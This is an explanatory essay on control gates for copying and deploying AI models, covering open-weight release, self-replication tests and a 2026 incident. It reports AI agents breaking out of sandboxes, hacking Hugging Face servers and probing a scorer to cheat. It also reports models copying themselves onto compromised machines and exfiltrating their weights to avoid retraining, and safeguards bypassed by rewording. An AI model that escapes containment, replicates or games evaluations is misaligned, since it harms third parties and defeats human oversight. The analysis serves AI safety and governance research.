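# Control gates on AI copying and deployment when many independent operators run the models

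## What a control gate is and what changes when many operators hold the model

A control gate is a point at which nobody may copy, modify or deploy an AI system until it meets a stated condition and someone with authority over the decision approves. OpenAI ran a simple one for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back without ever receiving the model itself, and a company that wanted to build a product with it had to ask permission first. According to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI did not want developers to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed.

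The condition here is that the product fits OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI decides whether it does. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a developer who was denied approval, or who got it and then broke the rules, had no copy of GPT-3 to fall back on. That changes once developers can download a model and run it on their own machines. The model's maker can still write rules and announce decisions, but it can't cut off access when somebody ignores them.

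### What an operator holds

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that models anyone can download range from less than 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest fit on a phone and the largest take up about six terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Copying the file takes no skill, but running the largest models takes a lot of expensive hardware, so copying and running are quite different places to put a gate.

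Whoever has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on extra data to adapt it to a task. Compression makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by storing each number less precisely (quantisation) or by training a new, smaller model on the old one's outputs (distillation). Distillation needs only outputs, so a customer who has never seen the weights can attempt it through the maker's service, and Shevlane suggests capping the number of queries for that reason. All of these methods produce derivatives, which are models made from the original that may behave differently from it. A permission that names the original file may not cover them.

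An operator (any person or organisation that runs a model, whether or not it made it) usually wraps the model in a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and keeps calling the model until the task is finished. The model and harness together make an agent. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses used for programming. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026, accounts that behaved like agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, while accounts that behaved like people averaged 6 turns. Because harnesses differ, two operators with identical weights may run very different systems, such as a translation aid and an agent that has the passwords to a company's servers.

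### Three routes from maker to operator

Models reach operators by three main routes, and the route determines who can repair a model, take it out of service, monitor its use or deny a user access.

| Route | Who can patch | Who can withdraw | Who can monitor | Who can refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the maker's servers | The maker | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Hosting by a licensed cloud company | The maker supplies the fix, the host installs it | The maker ends the licence, the host switches the model off | The host, and the maker as far as the contract allows | The host, or the maker through the contract |
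| Open download | Each operator, for its own copy | Nobody, for copies already out | Nobody, across all copies | Nobody, once an operator has a copy |

The middle row is still a central gate, but the maker depends on a host to act. Databricks, for example, lists the closed models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among those it hosts. The maker knows who the host is and has a contract with it.

Databricks also hosts GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. To a customer they look much the same as closed models like Claude, and the host can log requests and close accounts for both kinds. But a customer refused Claude by one host has few other places to get it, whereas a customer refused Kimi can try another host or download the weights. OpenRouter counted 131 companies serving models through its platform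 in 2026, up from 78, often with several competing to serve the same model. A host's refusal therefore keeps a customer from using an open-weight model only if the other hosts would also refuse and the customer lacks the hardware to run it.

### Structured access

Shevlane's chapter, the historical statement of the central gate, responded to a debate among AI researchers about "publication norms", meaning which models and code they should publish. Shevlane thought this framed the choice too narrowly. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool when run on the right computer. Under what Shevlane calls structured access, a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets someone into only certain rooms of a building.

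An AI system needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another one, to get around the use controls. The use controls depend on the second set because a model that declines to help with some task offers little protection if the user can retrain it to comply.

Publishing most of a system but withholding a piece does not get the same result. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive outputs. They released the model without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane argues that when a technology has good and bad uses, no amount of shared information allows only the good ones. A developer also cannot take back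 information it has shared or prevent recipients from sharing it further.

Shevlane describes some attempts to build the same controls into copies that run on the user's own hardware, including licence keys that expire, weights that work properly only with a secret key, and networks built so that any change to the weights ruins their performance. Some products need local controls like these, since a self-driving car cannot rely on an internet connection. Shevlane still calls local control an uphill struggle, because the user owns the computer.

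One objection to control gates is that they give a great deal of power to AI companies, which also have products to sell. Shevlane answers that the companies don't have to be the gatekeepers. A government could set the access rules, or an independent body could run a shared repository and decide on access for many developers. Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume, because it lets each user run the model as they like but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but somebody would have to build the institutions it describes. In the GPT-3 case, OpenAI wrote and applied the rules itself, partly for commercial reasons. Open release meets the objection by removing the gatekeeper, but it also leaves a public regulator with no way to control access.

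### Why release removes control

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own systems. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The central gate did not work especially well, since the bad update reached the public, but OpenAI could still reverse its decision. Later that year, it released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. According to the paper, the model was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If a similar fault came to light in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only post a corrected file and ask people to switch.

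Casper and colleagues give several reasons for the loss of control, including irreversibility and operators' ability to run a model without its filters. Much of the protection around a commercial model sits outside the weights, in separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A maker can ship these programs with an open-weight model, and they are valuable to operators who want them, but other operators can leave them off.

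Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the weights, even though the operator cannot delete them like a program. This can happen by accident, and researchers have found harmful behaviour surfacing after fine-tuning on harmless data. It is also done deliberately. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. At present, fine-tuning may not even be necessary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes testing two open-weight models on hacking tasks.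 One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

People can misuse closed models too. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. Closed and open-weight models differ in what the maker can do after the first successful attack. The maker of a closed model may notice the pattern, ban the account and fix the weakness for every user at once. AISI describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public.

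A company that serves its own model sees the traffic to it, so it can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and enforce its terms. No one sees all the traffic to an open-weight model, so no one can do this for every user. Researchers also have to rely on proxies such as download counts, which don't show how many copies are running or what people use them for.

The last difficulty is the length of the supply chain. A closed model is generally the product of one coordinated effort, but an open-weight model may pass through several groups, often in different countries. One group might train it, another fine-tune it, and a third compress the result and upload it under a new name. Any of them can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, and after an accident it is hard to say who is responsible. Missing filters and unrecallable copies make a gate's decision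 hard to enforce, while a long supply chain makes it unclear who should have asked for permission, and for which version.

Casper and colleagues consider the same lack of central control key to the benefits of open-weight models, including independent safety research, so the points above are not a case against release.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Losing the central gate over downloadable models would matter less if those models were weak or little used. Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, but newer measurements of general capability find a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a composite index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was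 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026.

The gap looks somewhat wider for hacking, the capability that worries governments most immediately. AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives 6 to 7 months for October.

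The shortest estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. None of these estimates is longer than a year. If the pattern holds, a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's central gate will appear in a downloadable model some months later, and a gate that covers only closed models will delay wider access by only that long. The pattern could break, though. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

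Estimates of use vary far more, mostly because they count different things. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the week of November 23, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the money because they cost much more per token. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens among Databricks' business customers rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. That figure covers only models that Databricks hosts, and it measures volume, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Spending records from the finance company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), show that in July only 6.1% of businesses that bought any AI paid for the kind of platform that serves open models. In a survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open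 models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, although the open models reached production less often.

OpenRouter and Databricks sit between users and models and can count the traffic, while Ramp tracks what its customers spend. An operator who downloads the weights and runs them on its own hardware does not appear in the traffic data, and is also the kind of operator a gate can restrict least.

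## Copying that no human has approved

Every copy discussed so far exists because a person downloaded a file or opened an account, and a gate can at least apply a rule to that person or refuse them access. An AI system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself on another machine without a human carrying out the steps, so there is no such person for a gate to restrict. A copy that no gate approved is unauthorised, and the owner of the machine may not know it is there.

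Researchers distinguish whether a system can copy itself (capability) from whether it tries to without being asked (inclination). Capability is easier to test, because a researcher can tell an agent to copy itself and count how often it succeeds.

### What the tests found

Two studies in 2025 separately tested parts of the self-replication process. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Pan and colleagues gave an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Black and colleagues built RepliBench, which divides replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting a model up on new hardware, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries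 on 15 of the benchmark's 20 kinds of task. Neither study required an agent to break into a machine and then copy itself onto it.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence in May 2026. Their agent started on a machine that held a model's weights and a harness. They instructed it to break into a second machine, find login details there and set up a working copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered queries.

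The researchers made the break-in easy. Each target was a web application with a single flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. They stored login details for the underlying machine inside the application, which is rarely done in real applications, and told the agent which machine to attack. The table gives results for seven of the ten models they tested against the first target.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model did not refuse | Success over all runs |
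|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

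Opus 4 made a working copy in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and nine months later Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 36 (81%). Better hacking explains little of this increase. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35. The newer model was better at the steps that resemble ordinary system administration, such as transferring a very large file and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Customers pay for that skill, so a developer can hardly train it away. During roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI dropped replication from the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

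Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT agents copy Qwen3.5-122B because the agents had no access to their own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test. The Qwen agents copied themselves, and the smaller one needs only a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

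In some runs the agent worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded a copy from there instead of transferring the weights from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. An open-weight model that spreads this way only has to transfer its harness and instructions, so a defender who watches for a huge transfer out of an infected machine would miss it.

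Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In repeated trials on simulated machines, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three steps without a retry. The targets differed from step to step, so the falling rates are not evidence that copies get worse.

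Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find its own targets, and they would need enough graphics memory to run the model. Few servers on the open internet have that much, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding ones that are also easy to break into. This may be less of an obstacle if a few captured machines can do the reasoning for the others, since the rest then wouldn't need special hardware. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an unsigned website, lists a University of Toronto experiment in which an AI-driven worm spread across a closed test network of 33 machines and used the captured graphics processors for its reasoning.

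Newer models have done better. In October 2026 Anthropic published its own tests, from which it had removed some of the security steps. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process, as did stronger models. Models under 30 billion parameters struggled to finish, according to Reuters. This roughly matches the result from Air and colleagues, whose 27-billion-parameter model failed in most runs. Anthropic also thinks small models may be months away from copying themselves onto household devices. KSL, which carried the same story, mentions smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic says such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".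 The claim about household devices is a forecast, but it concerns the same hardware limit that makes the Palisade result less worrying today.

### Whether models try without instructions

All of these agents were following instructions. There is less evidence about whether agents try to copy themselves without being told to, and it is more mixed. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success rates on its capability tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

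Other researchers have set up situations that led models to try to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a cluster of servers to run and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. These controlled evaluations show that some situations prompt this behaviour, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

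Whether an open-weight model is inclined to copy itself matters less than it might seem, because any operator can prompt it to. The larger Qwen model refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, but the refusals were inconsistent, and different wording got round them even without fine-tuning. Unprompted attempts are mainly a worry for careful operators, who would never tell a model to copy itself and may not be watching for it.

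### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents at one such operator, OpenAI, acted in ways that nobody had asked for during a test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards for the test, called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on those tasks caused much of what followed. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access and intended each agent to work alone.

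The only thing the agents shared was an internal store of software packages. During an earlier training run in May, an agent had used it to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and replied, and soon they were also using the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who responded when the store crashed in early July did not understand the messages. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

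OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: two from METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent between them in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found users' login credentials already exposed on the internet and used them to get further in. By OpenAI's count, between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, more credentials and some private data.

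OpenAI's first statement described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR's investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked. Agents had worked out within hours how to compute the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer ran no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took for authorisation.

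The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking out, breaking in and full escape. The July agents broke out of their sandboxes and into another company's servers, but they did not fully escape. In a full escape, the model itself would run on hardware its developer does not control. OpenAI's list of what the agents took from Hugging Face contains code, credentials and data but no model weights. The list doesn't prove that no weights moved, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that any did. The agents sent commands to distant machines while the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's computers.

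OpenAI could therefore still switch them off. It stopped the tests on July 20, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights. It found and shut down one last version from the same family six days later, on July 29, even though only OpenAI had the weights and the whole company was looking. No one could run a comparable search for a model with thousands of independent operators.

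People who have studied the episode disagree about how close it came to something worse. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that it was not really a case of AI running amok, and the narrowness of the agents' goal supports that. Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, worries about a different route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting deployment going on an AI company's own machines. Controls on weights leaving the company would miss this kind of unauthorised copy, because it never has to leave. Cotra's further step, from a hidden deployment to control of the company, is much more speculative.

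According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic checked its own records after the July disclosures about OpenAI and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April. Meta later reported intrusions by its models too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

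The defenders' experience complicates the case for central gates. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with leading commercial models. The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face complained in its disclosure, which Willison quotes, that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then used GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI has since put Hugging Face in a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access, so a central gate can allow for such cases, but a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval. GLM-5.2 also copied itself from end to end in Anthropic's October tests, and a rule that kept it off the internet would have denied it to defenders as well as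 attackers.

### Evolution among copies

If AI copies started making copies outside anyone's control, they might change, and the ones best at surviving might take over. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between AI companies already works like natural selection and will favour AI systems that put their own spread ahead of human interests. It is unsettled whether uncooperative systems spread better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models the competition between them, and its central estimate gives neither an advantage.

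In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more guarded version in the journal *PNAS*. They write about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires that systems make copies, that the copies vary in ways their own copies inherit, and that some variants leave more copies than others. They think such systems may emerge soon, and they distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody decides, and systems that are good at getting copied become common.

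Software has evolved both with and without people selecting for particular traits. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's critical essay on the paper, discusses the paper's examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, and those that score well on programming tests produce offspring. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests. Tierra is a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception appeared there without anyone selecting for them, although the programs never left the simulation.

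The authors' most important claim for control gates is that any control short of perfect "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". Suppose a gate stops 95% of unauthorised copies and the other 5% go on to reproduce. If those copies got through because of some heritable trait, that trait will be more common in the next generation, just as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. The authors conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be centralised and complete, and open release gives up that kind of control.

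The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* doesn't present breeding AI as safe either. It explains that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't make an animal harder to control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might make AI harder to control.

Boudry, a philosopher, accepts much of this. Boudry agrees that if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, attempts to wipe them out would favour the ones hardest to kill. Boudry also thinks that some will probably get loose eventually. The dispute is about how soon that might happen and how bad it would be.

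Müller and colleagues argued that open-weight models already look more like an ecosystem than a farm, because copying is easy and many different people influence which versions survive. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, however many of them there are. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan. Their varied preferences also make it less likely that everything converges on one selfish type. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for hacking is also a breeder, though one with bad aims.

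This seems right about how models change today, since people still choose which derivatives to make and keep. It is less reassuring for someone designing a gate, because a person can deliberately breed models for evasion and would get there faster than blind selection. The Palisade agents needed one prompt to start copying, and it makes little difference to the owner of an infected server whether a criminal prompted the copying or the behavior evolved over thousands of generations.

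Boudry also argues that intelligence does not entail a wish for survival or dominance. Chess programs play far better than humans and are no harder to control. In the July incident, which came after the exchange in *PNAS*, nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account suggests that the agents wanted to survive, and several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But OpenAI still lost control of them for several days because they were trying to pass a test.

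The incident is also some evidence that breeding itself can go wrong. OpenAI decided which behaviour to reward, so this was a breeder scenario with a single breeder. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this probing. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes this problem, arguing that breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and so can miss rare but catastrophic failures. However, OpenAI's response fits Boudry's picture, because the company withdrew the model and began training its successors against the behaviour, as a breeder would with a dangerous dog.

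Boudry judges the size of the danger by comparing rogue AI to computer viruses. Virus writers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades, and some viruses change their own code, yet the result has been costly but never catastrophic. Similarly, parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. A rogue AI would break this pattern only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond, which Boudry finds very implausible.

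The Palisade results make the comparison with computer viruses less reassuring, though they don't refute it. The agents in the chain found a different way into each machine without a human writing new attacks, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare that with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intrusion. But their targets had no defences, while Hugging Face, which had some, noticed more skilled, real attackers and disclosed the intrusion within about a week of its start. A virus is also tiny and runs almost anywhere, whereas the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and need expensive chips. For now, these hardware requirements probably do more than defenders to limit the spread of AI copies, but that protection weakens as small models improve.

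In their reply, published on July 2, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that regulators should not wait for certainty when the worst outcome is the collapse of society. They also write that Pan and colleagues have already shown self-replication without explicit prompting, and that Air and colleagues have shown it through hacking. The second study only partly supports them, because its agents had explicit instructions.

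Neither study shows evolution, as both papers acknowledge. The copies in the Palisade chain had the same weights and prompt as the original. In the wider set of experiments, agents set up their copies somewhat differently, for instance with other startup scripts, but nobody has shown that such differences help a copy to spread. To test whether imperfect control selects for copies that escape it, a researcher would need a large population of copies with heritable differences and would have to remove some of them over many generations. Nobody has reported doing that with language models. The analogy with antibiotics is a good reason to expect the effect if copies ever multiply in that way, but the experiments so far show only that copying has become feasible.

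## What the specification of a gate has to state

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make three proposals for keeping evolvable AI under control. The first is to gate replication, so that systems copy themselves only with permission. The second is to treat model variants as genetic material, tracking fine-tuned models, merges and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) much as a breeder tracks bloodlines. The third is to reshape selection, so that deceiving people or evading control does not help a system spread.

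Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the assessment of the risk but doubt that a regulator could enforce the proposed controls, because nobody has defined when a system has become evolvable enough to need them. Besides that threshold, the specification of a gate has to state which events it covers, what evidence an applicant must provide, who decides, what happens if no decision is made, what descendants inherit, how permission ends and who checks. A company that runs its own gate can leave these questions open and settle them internally later, but separate operators will each answer them for themselves.

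*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that splits a large task among copies of itself. Each copy starts with the instructions and notes of the agent that made it, and can change both. Suppose 500 firms run such an agent on an open-weight model. They have all agreed to a one-sentence rule, "The agent may not replicate without approval," and they all intend to comply.

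### Which events need permission

At one firm, an agent starts 300 more instances of itself on a server that already has the weights loaded, and the firm does not count this as replication because no file has moved. A second firm would count those instances, but it lets its agent write a new agent with different instructions, which it regards as ordinary programming. A third counts both as replication but lets its agent fine-tune itself overnight, because the number of models stays the same. A fourth gives its agent the password to the company's cloud account, and nobody there connects this with copying.

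OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lists such events for the company's own models: new frontier models, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the "High" capability level, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need no further measures, unless there is reason to suspect a big jump in ability. This exemption is sensible for a company that makes all the versions itself and can notice a jump. Among 500 firms, however, one may fine-tune a version that another has already fine-tuned, and each can truthfully report a small change while nobody measures their combined effect.

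Another way is to attach permission to the whole system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes machine-readable certificates that state whether a particular system may run in a particular place. A certificate covers a deployment, written as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U): the model, its data, the actions it can take, the part humans play, the technical controls and the intended use. The fourth firm's cloud password changes A, so under this definition the firm has a new deployment and needs a new decision. But some agents change all the time. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a run. If every edit needed a certificate, the agent would be useless, so the specification also has to list the edits that don't need one.

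Because any list may leave something out, Cadotte wants a guarantee that covers every state the population can reach and that survives the changes descendants inherit. This requirement can be called closure, since in mathematics a set is closed under an operation if the operation never leads out of it. If an agent covered by the gate copies itself, edits its notes, merges with another version, moves to a new machine, writes a helper, or does anything else the rules allow, in any order, the gate must also cover every agent that results. If one route leads outside, agents can leave by it however well the firm guards the others. Cadotte takes an example from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who showed that an agent under restrictions on modifying itself can get around them by building a successor externally. A coding agent has this route from the first day because its job is to write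 software.

Closure is easier when reproduction needs a factory. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) considered physical robots that produce offspring with altered designs, and proposed limiting reproduction to one or a few centres. Staff there could count the robots, cap the number built each day, test new robots before release and halt everything with a kill switch. To guard against reproduction elsewhere, which Eiben and colleagues think very unlikely, every robot could depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Software that runs on ordinary computers has no obvious equivalent. The 500 firms already have machines that can run the model, and they can download the weights for free. A company can act as the reproduction centre if it keeps its weights private, but it gives up that role when it releases them.

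### The threshold

Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. It looks for five properties:

- The system can replicate or create new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later instances.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or tool creation.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or market performance.
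- The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or institutional workflows.

The coding agent arguably has all five properties once a firm starts keeping the copies that work best. Rana and Singh do not give a score for each property or say how many should trigger controls, so two firms could assess the same agent and disagree.

Their conditions for release are firmer. An agent must not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Its variants must be signed and revocable, it must run in a sandbox, an independent party must log its risky tool calls, and it must pass shutdown tests that the developer set in advance. Most firms would agree on whether an agent can rent a server on its own, but they would agree less about what "unsupervised" means. One firm might take supervision to mean that a person approves each copy, and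 another that someone skims the log once a week.

### How two laboratories stopped gating on replication

People can also disagree about what a numerical threshold requires. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, required AI safety level 3 safeguards for a model that showed signs it could replicate autonomously. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, one person read the policy as assigning level 3 to any model that scored 50% on the replication tests. Another replied that such a score was a "yellow line". They disagreed about whether Anthropic could still use its own judgement on a model that reached it, even though both had studied the text and it applied to only one company.

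Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic then weakened the threshold in two steps. Version 2.0, in 2024, turned replication into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require level 3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the level 3 thresholds. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 announcement, complained that the company had not explained the first change. The current version, 3.4, in force since July 8, presents capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses autonomy largely by how likely a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) is to cause a catastrophe. That is arguably the more important question, but it is harder to turn into a gate, because a tester can't count a model's aims the way they can count working copies.

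Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. It then split the category up, kept self-improvement among the tracked risks, which can hold back a release, and moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, saying the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria replication fails. It says it could make replication a tracked risk again, but sets no test score that would require it to.

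In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's reason plainly wrong, since the RepliBench results had come out the same week. He also objected to defending only against dangers one can describe in detail. OpenAI's choice is more defensible than this suggests, because its definition of replication leaves out harm done through abilities it already tracks, such as hacking. A model that spread by breaking into servers could still come under the cybersecurity gate. But better hacking explained little of the jump in copying that Air and colleagues measured, and an agent that has its operator's cloud password can copy itself without hacking anything.

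OpenAI's position may soon change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has no separate threshold for replication. The framework does include a loss-of-control scale, which OpenAI calls largely exploratory, and one example in the top tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

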